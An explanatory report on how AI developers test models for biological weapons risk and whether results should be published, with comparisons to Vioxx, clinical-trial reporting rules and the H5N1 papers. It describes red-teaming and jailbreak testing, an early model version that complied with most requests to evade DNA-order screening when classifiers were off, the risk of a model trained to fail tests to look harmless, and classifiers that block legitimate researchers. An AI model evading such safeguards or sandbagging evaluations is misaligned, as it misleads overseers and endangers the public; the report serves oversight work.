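# Public Disclosure and Oversight of AI Developers' Biosecurity Evaluations

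## What AI developers test for biological risk, and who sees the results

A biosecurity evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious biological harm, or whether the model's safeguards would prevent it. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run these tests before releasing a new model, usually together with tests for chemical weapons risk. A model that can help a graduate student work out why a virus experiment failed can give the same help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. In the worst case, a biological attack could kill as many people as a pandemic.

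AI developers do most of the testing themselves. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company ran most of its evaluations of these models in-house. So the same company chooses the test, runs it, decides how much the score matters and whether to release the model, and writes the account that everyone else reads. Some outside groups also test models, and a few laws now require certain disclosures, but the public still learns about a model's biological abilities mainly from its developer.

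### Four kinds of test

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, to test what a model knows or can do on paper. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, counted benchmarks as about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One prominent benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and this score is the baseline for comparing models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

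Ho and Berg argue that a low benchmark score is good evidence of low risk, but a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult. Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to real research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one from OpenAI in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. The answers come from 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model cannot answer from memory.

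In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model, which shows how much a knowledgeable and persistent person can get. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists develop attack scenarios with the model and grade its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median grade was 2, which means the help would save an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0. The panels were small, so the results depend heavily on who was on them.

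In an uplift trial, one group of people attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with ordinary tools such as internet search. The difference between their results is the model's contribution. This test comes closest to addressing people's main worry, that a model could help someone succeed who would otherwise have failed. However, these trials are slow. In explaining a revision of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) complained that more powerful models are already available by the time a long laboratory study ends.

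Safeguard tests measure whether users can get at a model's dangerous abilities. A model with such abilities may still be reasonably safe to sell if users cannot reach them. Safeguards usually have two layers. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate program called a classifier screens inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous material. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without classifiers, using requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The system refused every request with both layers on, but an early version of the model refused only 2.1% when the classifiers were off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without classifiers.

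### Why testers switch the refusals off

Developers run many capability tests on a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests. Anthropic calls this version "helpful-only" and SecureBio calls its equivalent "railfree". If a model declines to answer a virology question, a grader marks the answer wrong, so a dangerous model can score low because it refused. Testing without refusals also measures what the model can do when its safeguards are bypassed or removed after release. Users find jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards), developers lift some restrictions for trusted customers, and a thief who copied the model could strip the safeguards out.

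One drawback of testing helpful-only models is that they differ slightly from the released versions. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for red-teaming and several benchmarks. That snapshot still sometimes refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspects that its scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the finished model, which "modestly" lowers the company's confidence in its conclusions. Anthropic mentions the earlier snapshot only in its detailed account. In the summary of findings, it writes that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot.

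### The thresholds

To interpret a model's test scores, developers compare them with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a known weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

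CB-2 concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model reaches the threshold if it lets that team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists (the policy suggests hundreds). "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a model can reach the threshold even if it is only slightly more dangerous than last year's.

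OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar pair of levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 edition, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without a human. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a new framework was on the way, but the old levels were still in use in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biological tests for High and Critical. The company placed both of its new models at High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

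The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single "critical capability level" for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The level depends on how much a model helps actors with low to medium resources to cause severe harm. It does not separate known weapons from novel ones, so a Google result does not correspond exactly to Anthropic's terms.

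### One evaluation from start to finish

In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has stricter biological safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's many tests of the model included two long virology tasks, which readers can trace from testing to publication.

The evaluations begin with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. The one used here, CB-1, is a person or group with basic training trying to produce a known weapon. Anthropic publishes that description, but not which pathogen the tasks involve or which steps it considers hardest.

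Anthropic developed the tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. The model acts as an agent, taking many steps on its own, and has to design a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from beginning to end. Anthropic can see the tasks, the marking scheme and everything the model wrote, while outside readers get a one-line description and a reference to earlier system cards.

The model scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. Only someone with the transcripts can tell whether it lost points for trivial slips or for a mistake that would have ruined the attempt.

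Anthropic had set 0.80 as the score above which it would consider a result notable, and the model exceeded it on both tasks. The system card doesn't explain how Anthropic chose that number. Exceeding it doesn't establish that the model has reached the CB-1 threshold, which is defined in words and has no formula linking it to the score. Anthropic's staff weigh the score with other evidence. The model scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 0.221 for experts. On a test of designing DNA that would evade suppliers' screening, it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic intends to drop that test because it doubts that the scores are a good indication of whether the designs would work. The company concluded that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold" and treated it as though it had.

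The release decision followed from that. Anthropic had treated earlier models the same way, so it already had classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against model theft. It released Fable 5.1 with its predecessor's biological safeguards and judged the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". The public sees the decision and the main reasons for it, but not any objections staff raised along the way.

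The published results of the two virology tasks consist of one sentence and a bar chart in a document of more than 200 pages.

The CB-2 verdict on the same model is harder for outsiders to follow because it depends less on scores. On a task of designing RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2, mainly because red-teamers and other participants found that it rarely had new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made errors that only an expert would catch. These are legitimate reasons, but readers see only the ratings and a summary of the comments that decided the matter, not the conversations that produced them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, starts with this dependence on human-intensive evaluations. Mythos 5.1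 may also be only slightly below the threshold. Anthropic wrote in June that the CB-2 call on the previous model, Mythos 5, was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### Three kinds of document

A safety framework is a company's standing policy that sets out the thresholds and what the company intends to do when a model reaches them. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the *Preparedness Framework* are examples.

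A model report, which companies call a system card or model card, comes out with a new model and contains its test results.

A risk report is periodic and covers all of a developer's models together, including how well the safeguards have worked. Anthropic promises one every three to six months. It may redact passages, but it promises to disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full text. Mythos 5.1's scores are therefore in the model report, while Anthropic's reasons for considering the remaining risk low are in the August 2026 risk report, which predates the model. Companies also publish separate compliance documents, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) issued in May to show how its practices fit new laws.

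Developers' testing and reporting began as a voluntary promise in July 2023, when seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, told the White House that they would test their models for dangers, including biological ones, and report publicly on what the models could do. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. OpenAI followed with its own policy in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic has said it hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would copy one another's safeguards and governments would eventually write the good ones into law. Some of this happened. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, traces rules in California, New York and the European Union partly to these frameworks. But companies can easily change voluntary policies. The first version of Anthropic's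 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version separated what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and by July 2026 the policy was in its ninth version.

### Who the results are for

Ho and Berg ask whom these evaluations are meant to inform, and the answer affects how much a company can reasonably print.

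The case for giving the public access to the results rests on public accountability, a developer's duty to explain its decisions to the public or its representatives, who can question them and impose consequences. Full publication can create two kinds of danger. An information hazard is the risk that true information, such as a detailed account of a successful attack plan, will spread to people who can misuse it. An attention hazard arises when publicity alerts would-be attackers to a possibility they had not considered, even if it gives them no details.

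Trusted experts can see more than the public because they can keep secrets and know what to look for. SecureBio, for example, worked with versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that no customer can obtain. It received the model on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release.

Other developers need enough detail about a test's method to run it on their own models, but they seldom get it. Ho and Berg found that, outside the public benchmarks, it was rare to know how one company's model would do on another company's test, so a model could look safer because its maker had tested it less.

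Governments can act on some information that would be dangerous to publish. For models that reach CB-2, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying specific routes to a weapon, work out how authorities might detect and respond to them early, and give this material to policymakers, but it does not promise to make the material public.

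## The case for public disclosure

Writing up biosecurity tests takes staff time, the results can embarrass the company, and some details are dangerous to print. People who favor publication despite these drawbacks have several separate reasons. Some of the reasons support telling the public, while others only require that a few competent people know. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), which proposes a standard for how model reports should describe chemical and biological tests, gives several of them.

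### The arguments

A pandemic started with a model's help would mostly kill people who had never used the model. Those people didn't agree to the risk and have no say in whether the model is released. Even if no one suspects a company of wrongdoing, it owes the strangers it exposes to a serious danger an explanation of why it thinks the danger is acceptable, and they can't challenge that explanation without seeing the evidence behind it.

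It is less clear how much disclosure is required. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who thinks the public needs to know that the most powerful models "are being reviewed for high-end national security risks". A government could meet that demand by announcing that a review had taken place, without releasing any scores. Justifying the publication of results also requires the claim that people have a right to judge the reasoning themselves, or through experts they trust.

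Another reason for disclosure is that developers have a financial conflict of interest. A developer loses revenue with every delay to a release, yet it interprets its own borderline scores. People with that much at stake tend to settle doubtful questions in their own favour, often without noticing. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* that AI companies "kind of both do the homework and grade the homework". McCaslin and colleagues add that testers also make honest mistakes under the pressure of tight commercial deadlines.

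Because a company has a conflict of interest when it tests its own models, somebody else should check the tests, and readers shouldn't rely on the company's verdict alone. A regulator or an auditor could do the checking in confidence, so the conflict of interest doesn't by itself give the public a right to see the results.

Biosecurity evaluation is also a young science without settled methods, so the people who design a test will miss some of its faults. Outsiders can find those faults only if they know what the testers did. Transformer cites an independent analyst who studied OpenAI's published tests of its o1-preview model. The analyst couldn't tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Nobody outside the company could have raised that doubt if OpenAI hadn't published its tests.

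McCaslin and colleagues give a smaller example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. The report includes results from ProtocolQA, a public benchmark about laboratory protocols, but OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but anyone who compares the score with older ones will be misled unless OpenAI documents the change well. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report won't let outsiders repeat a test that uses private questions or a private version of the model. Outsiders can still check the reasoning, and other developers can copy the good methods.

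Publishing test results can also give early notice to the people responsible for vaccines, disease surveillance and checks on DNA orders. These people work outside AI companies, and their defenses take longer to improve than models do. McCaslin and colleagues think early notice matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer can't recall. A system card published on the day of release gives a health service no head start, and Wildeford wants companies to disclose a dangerous ability closer to the time they notice it.

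Strictly, this is a reason to tell governments and biosecurity experts before telling the public. But the people who could use a warning include health officials, vaccine makers and DNA suppliers in many countries, and no developer has a complete list of them. A public statement in general terms would reach those a private briefing missed.

Finally, McCaslin and colleagues argue that good evidence protects against too much caution as well as too little. Safeguards can impede legitimate work, since a classifier that blocks a bioterrorist will sometimes block a vaccine researcher. Legislators who can't see test results have to rely on the companies' warnings or on their own fears, and may restrict models that pose little danger. Published results could correct such mistakes, particularly since, as Ho and Berg argued, low benchmark scores are good evidence of low risk. This works only if developers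 publish the bad results along with the good ones, because readers learn very little from a reassuring report if they would never have been shown an alarming one.

### Volkswagen, Vioxx and tobacco

McCaslin and colleagues use cases from other industries to show what can happen when companies control the evidence about their own products. They chose cases that went badly, so their list doesn't show how often companies mislead the public, and they don't accuse any AI developer of similar fraud. The cases are still useful because the reporting failed differently in each.

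Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by fitting its diesel cars with software that detected an official test and cut emissions until it ended. A fuller report of those tests would only have contained more false figures. Independent measurements of cars on the road exposed the fraud, so this example supports outside testing more than disclosure.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Volkswagen had to get around a legal limit and a test designed by others, whereas AI developers mostly design their own biological tests and set their own thresholds, so they could get a convenient result without falsifying anything. Outsiders could also buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but they can't test a helpful-only model unless the developer gives them one.

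Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, is a clearer case of selective reporting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. A trial of more than 8,000 arthritis patients then found that Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than an older drug, naproxen, but that patients on naproxen had fewer heart attacks. The researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart, which made Vioxx look harmless. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases, reports that a 2002 analysis added unpublished data from FDA reports and found that serious cardiovascular events were significantly more common among patients taking Vioxx.

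The published account of another Vioxx trial left out some of the deaths. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and had written the initial version of the paper, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* attributes about 10,000 deaths in the United States to the drug, while *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000. Writing for Merck in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that the company had acted improperly "simply false".

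In the Vioxx case, a few missing numbers changed the meaning of a trial, and outsiders discovered this once they had the numbers. Confidential review by the FDA had not been enough. The agency prepared two reports on possible cardiovascular harm in February 2001 but required only precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. This is a good argument for having more than one expert reader. However, Vioxx stayed on sale for about two years after the 2002 analysis, so wider scrutiny didn't bring quick action either.

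The Vioxx trials counted heart attacks in real patients. A biosecurity evaluation's scores are only a proxy for an attack that nobody has carried out, so an outsider with every transcript would still have to estimate the danger. Disclosure could also be riskier than it was for Vioxx, because heart attack figures are no use to a terrorist, but a transcript of a model planning a biological attack could be an information hazard.

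Plenty of tobacco research was published, yet cigarette companies promoted smoking as safe for decades with the help of flawed studies and scientists they had chosen to fund. So people reading an outside test of an AI model need to know who chose and paid for it, and how good it was. AI developers have different motives from tobacco companies, which denied the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves warned that their models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company may even benefit from a reputation for building powerful systems, so outsiders have reason to check alarming claims as well as comforting ones.

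### What reporting rules did for clinical trials

Medicine also has long experience with reporting standards. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials, as a precedent for their proposal. Researchers have also measured the effects of a legal duty to report, created by the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The Act required companies and universities to register many trials, and later post the results, on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov. According to *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and specify the outcomes they will measure. Early registration makes it harder to replace a disappointing outcome with a more favorable one later. Sponsors then have 12 months from the final data collection for the main outcome to report results, including every serious adverse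 event.

*Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017) examined 183 trials supporting new heart and diabetes drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014, and compared trials that finished before the Act took effect with later ones.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov | 70% | 100% |
| Posted results there | 28% | 90% |
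| Published in a journal | 89% | 97% |
| Published account agreed with the FDA reviewer's interpretation | 84% | 97% |

Before the law, 15 of 93 published articles were more positive than the FDA reviewer had been, compared with 2 of 76 afterwards. No article in either period was more negative.

This is encouraging, but the study has no comparison group, so the law may not account for all of the improvement. Medical journals have also made registration a condition of publication, and the later trials had better results, which left their sponsors with fewer unfavorable results to withhold.

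A broader study, *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020), had much less favourable results. It examined more than 4,000 trials that were due to report. Only 41% reported by the deadline, and late reports brought the total to 64% (InSight+, 2020). Compliance wasn't improving, which DeVito and colleagues attributed to a lack of enforcement. Drug companies complied more often than sponsors outside industry and government, and sponsors with many trials complied more often than those with few, according to HealthExec.

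These findings are compatible. Phillips and colleagues looked only at trials that companies had submitted to win approval for a drug. Those companies knew that the FDA would read the results, and they couldn't sell the drug without them. Many of the other trials didn't face this kind of review.

Even results that sponsors do post may be unreliable. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared registry entries with articles about late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases. These discrepancies were visible only because each trial had two public accounts, just as Phillips and colleagues needed the FDA's published reviews to detect a positive slant. Readers of an AI model report often have only the developer's account, though SecureBio's public report on GPT-6.2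 Astra gives them a second one.

### Objections

One objection is that most people can't interpret the results. An untrained reader who saw that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test could easily conclude that the model is a better virologist than they are. Many people also have no view about who should judge a model's safety. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey in which 56% of adults said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe.

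Hardly any patients read clinical trial data, but they benefited from the Vioxx analysis because specialists read the data for them. Academics, journalists, biosecurity groups and rival developers can do the same for AI, as long as the reports contain enough detail for experts to find flaws. Since few members of the public will read the technical reports, developers have good reason to add a plain summary, but experts still need the full report.

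A more serious problem is that public accountability requires consequences, and publication doesn't guarantee them. Transformer reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both companies had made the 2023 promise to the White House. Outsiders noticed and complained but had no power to do more.

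Defenders of disclosure reply that nobody can enforce a rule without knowing what companies do. Wildeford argues that publication makes it harder for companies to "pretend their models are safer and more reliable than they are". DeVito and colleagues suggested that public audits naming each clinical trial sponsor might help until regulators enforced the law. Disclosure does seem to help, because it gives customers, journalists and legislators information they can act on, but the trial data suggest that it is a weak substitute for enforcement.

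A heavy reporting duty could also reward companies that test less. If a law requires developers to publish every test they run, those that run the fewest have the least to write up and explain away. Bettelheim and Owens report a warning from researchers at several universities that developers already often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments. A costly duty would also be hardest on small developers, and small sponsors were the worst at reporting clinical trials.

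McCaslin and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that a common template would make reports quicker to write. That reduces the burden but leaves the incentive to skip tests, so the objection seems correct that a duty to publish works badly without a duty to test. Drug companies can't avoid reporting by skipping trials, because the FDA won't approve a drug without them. AI developers would need an equivalent requirement, such as a minimum set of tests for every model above a certain level of general ability, together with a duty to state which tests they left out.

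### Calls for mandatory outside testing

Twenty organisations and five individuals asked the US Senate for a duty of this kind in a letter on September 16, 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter and signed it alongside groups as varied as Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories welcome the companies' voluntary commitments to transparency but consider them insufficient without binding federal standards. They write that "auditing of AI models must be both mandatory and conducted independently", and they ask Congress not to override stronger state laws.

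The letter does not mention biological weapons. It responded to whistleblowers and to that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents. It calls for "transparent" evaluations but doesn't specify who would do the audits or how much of the findings the public would see.

Less than two weeks later, President Trump announced that technology executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

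Polls show strong support for going further. Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, and asked whether the law should make AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" on their strongest models. Of those surveyed, 55% were strongly in favour, another 34% were in favour, and 11% were opposed. Independent review before release was equally popular.

Support was lower when pollsters included arguments against a proposal. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, one question described both government tests for dangers such as bioweapons and critics' fears of too much government influence and slower American AI development. Of the respondents, 59% supported the testing, 23% opposed it and 18% weren't sure. When asked to choose between required and voluntary government review before release, 65%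 preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review. The wording may partly explain the gap between 59% and Verasight's 89%, but the proposals also differed, and Verasight's published answers include no "not sure" option.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27. 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 9% were against. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders. On the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, so developers with convincing safety results have a reason to show them.

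People also seem to prefer experts to officials as testers. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that in an earlier Gallup survey, 72% of adults thought independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48% thought the government should, and 37% thought each company should. Some respondents chose more than one. None of these pollsters asked whether developers should publish biological test results in particular, or mentioned that some of the details could help an attacker.

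## The case for keeping some results confidential

A developer may leave details out of a published biosecurity evaluation for any of six reasons. Each reason applies to different details and for a different length of time, so one that justifies withholding a test transcript may not justify withholding a score.

### Six reasons for withholding

| Reason | Details it covers | Who could exploit them | How long it lasts | Would a summary or redacted example be safe? |
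|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Attack plans, full threat models, transcripts containing dangerous advice | Attackers who lack the knowledge | Until the knowledge is easy to find elsewhere or defences make it useless | Usually |
| Attention hazard | Which threats or models look most promising | Attackers who hadn't thought of them | Until the idea is common knowledge | Often not |
| Unfixed weakness | A working jailbreak or a gap in a classifier | Anyone who can use the model | Until the developer fixes it | Yes, if it identifies neither the model nor the method |
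| Leaked test questions | Questions, answers and marking schemes | Developers whose models train on them, deliberately or not | As long as anyone uses the test | Yes |
| Trade secrets | Training data, private datasets, some elicitation methods | Competitors | As long as the secret has commercial value | Usually |
| Contracts and national security law | Whatever the contract or law specifies | Foreign governments, attackers or a partner's competitors | Until the contract ends or officials lift the restriction | Depends on the wording |

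*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) suggests ways to judge how serious an information hazard is. It compares a harmful project to a puzzle. The piece that is hardest to find is the most dangerous to publish, and any piece matters less while many others are missing. The hazard also depends on who the likely attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers would probably make an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it does little harm, but a large number of unskilled attackers might never make it. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with only basic training, so tests for it may contain facts that are worth withholding even though an expert would find them obvious.

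Removing a few words is sometimes enough to make evaluation material safe to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reports on benchmarks include one example question with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, taken out. Transcripts are harder to redact because a red-teaming conversation may be dangerous throughout. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full transcripts help outside evaluators verify results and spot faulty methods, but may also reveal hazardous information.

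With an attention hazard, the main finding may be the dangerous part, in which case a summary is no safer than the full report. The Forum advises against singling out models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. But attention hazards diminish once the information is public. Anthropic and OpenAI have already said publicly that their models were close to helping non-experts make biological weapons, so attackers would learn very little from another general statement to that effect, though they could still learn a lot from a named pathogen or an overlooked method of attack.

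An unfixed weakness is the most urgent of the six reasons for confidentiality because anyone can copy a jailbreak without knowing any biology. It is also usually the shortest-lived reason. The Forum suggests developers could share the details more widely after fixing the problem, or after a preset time such as 12 months.

Developers can't fix a gap in a model's safeguards once its weights are public. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the US government about specialised biological models, says that looking for such gaps in a model with public weights isn't useful and could show attackers how to get round the safeguards.

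Test questions are kept confidential mainly to keep the test valid, and only to a small extent because of terrorists. If a model has seen the questions and answers in training, it can score well from memory, and the test no longer measures its ability. A company that has the questions could also train a model to fail them and look harmless. SecureBio therefore doesn't give companies the answers to its private tests, and reports only overall statistics so that they can't optimise for particular tasks. It also has a second set of tasks that it shares with nobody. If a model does much better on the shared set, it may have seen those tasks before. These concerns don't justify hiding a score, the number of questions or the human baseline.

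Keeping trade secrets protects the company, but the same detail can be both commercially valuable and dangerous. The Forum wants developers to withhold the specific data that made a model better at a biological benchmark, citing misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards. Its experts disagreed about disclosing elicitation methods. Many wanted developers to publish them, because a low score means little if testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities. As a compromise, the Forum proposes publishing the hours spent on elicitation, or general principles such as whether the model had tools.

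Finally, some restrictions come from outside the company. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies gave the risk of violating export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology and technical information to foreigners, as one reason for their silence. Contracts can also restrict disclosure, but they are a weaker excuse than laws because the developer agreed to their terms. In either case, the company can normally say what kind of restriction applies.

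### The H5N1 papers

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011 and 2012 over two studies of H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infected people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections died. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States and Japan each produced a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

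US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of independent experts, what the journals should do. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the members' explanation. They thought governments needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but that the methods might help someone create a pandemic.

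The board could only advise. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the journals and researchers agreed to the board's request, but that *Science* wanted a written government plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Flu researchers also paused this kind of experiment, for 60 days at first and eventually for about a year.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people to read the full and redacted versions of papers on the H5N1 flu virus. The group included the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They concluded that redaction wasn't viable, because laboratories in many countries needed the details to watch for dangerous mutations and no system existed for sending those details securely. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing,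 since the methods weren't new. The group preferred full publication, after a public explanation of the research and a review of laboratory safety.

The researchers revised their papers and the board met again at the end of March. This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further changes, and said the paper should not include information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

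NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the arguments for and against publishing the revised papers. The majority thought the papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term, that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, and that withholding them could damage the international cooperation on which pandemic preparedness depends. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would "immediately and directly" enable misuse. It doubted that knowing the mutations would help much immediately, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible strain in real time.

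The government accepted the board's advice on April 20, as *The Scientist* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

People gave different explanations for the board's reversal. The official explanation was that new information had made the papers look less dangerous and more useful. Kawaoka gave much the same explanation in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. But board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work" because no agency was willing to distribute the details. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the research, also rejected a charge that it had slanted the board's agenda, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues considered the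 arguments for and against publication still largely unresolved.

The dispute provides better evidence about how to withhold information than about whether to withhold it. Redaction requires a way to get the removed details to the people who can use them. Both the majority and the minority of the board called for such a system, and in August 2026 *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommended secure platforms with different levels of access.

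The request for secrecy was also badly timed. It came after the researchers had finished the work, and the argument attracted worldwide attention, as Epstein (2025) recalls in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy can advertise the hazard. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists four such disputes, including H5N1, and all four ended in a decision to publish. Perhaps reviewers exaggerated the dangers at first, or perhaps a finished paper is very hard to stop. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* gives some support to the second explanation, since US policy allowed open publication or classification and almost nothing in between.

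### How a test result differs from a laboratory method

A benchmark score such as 0.81 records only how well a model performed. It contains no instructions for building a weapon, whereas the H5N1 papers described how to make the virus transmissible between mammals.

Useful information and dangerous information also overlap less in AI evaluations than in the H5N1 research. Surveillance laboratories needed to know the H5N1 mutations, and so would an attacker. Someone checking whether an AI company tested its model properly mostly needs the number of tasks, the baseline, the amount of elicitation and the reasoning that connects the score to the threshold. Those details are of little use to an attacker. Checking whether the tasks are realistic does require seeing them, but a few trusted experts can do that.

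In one respect, though, publishing a test result can be more dangerous than publishing a method. The H5N1 methods were useful only to people with a laboratory and considerable skill. A report that a particular model gives excellent advice and has weak safeguards points readers to a source that will also answer their follow-up questions. This danger usually ends when the developer fixes or withdraws the model, whereas a laboratory method can remain usable for decades.

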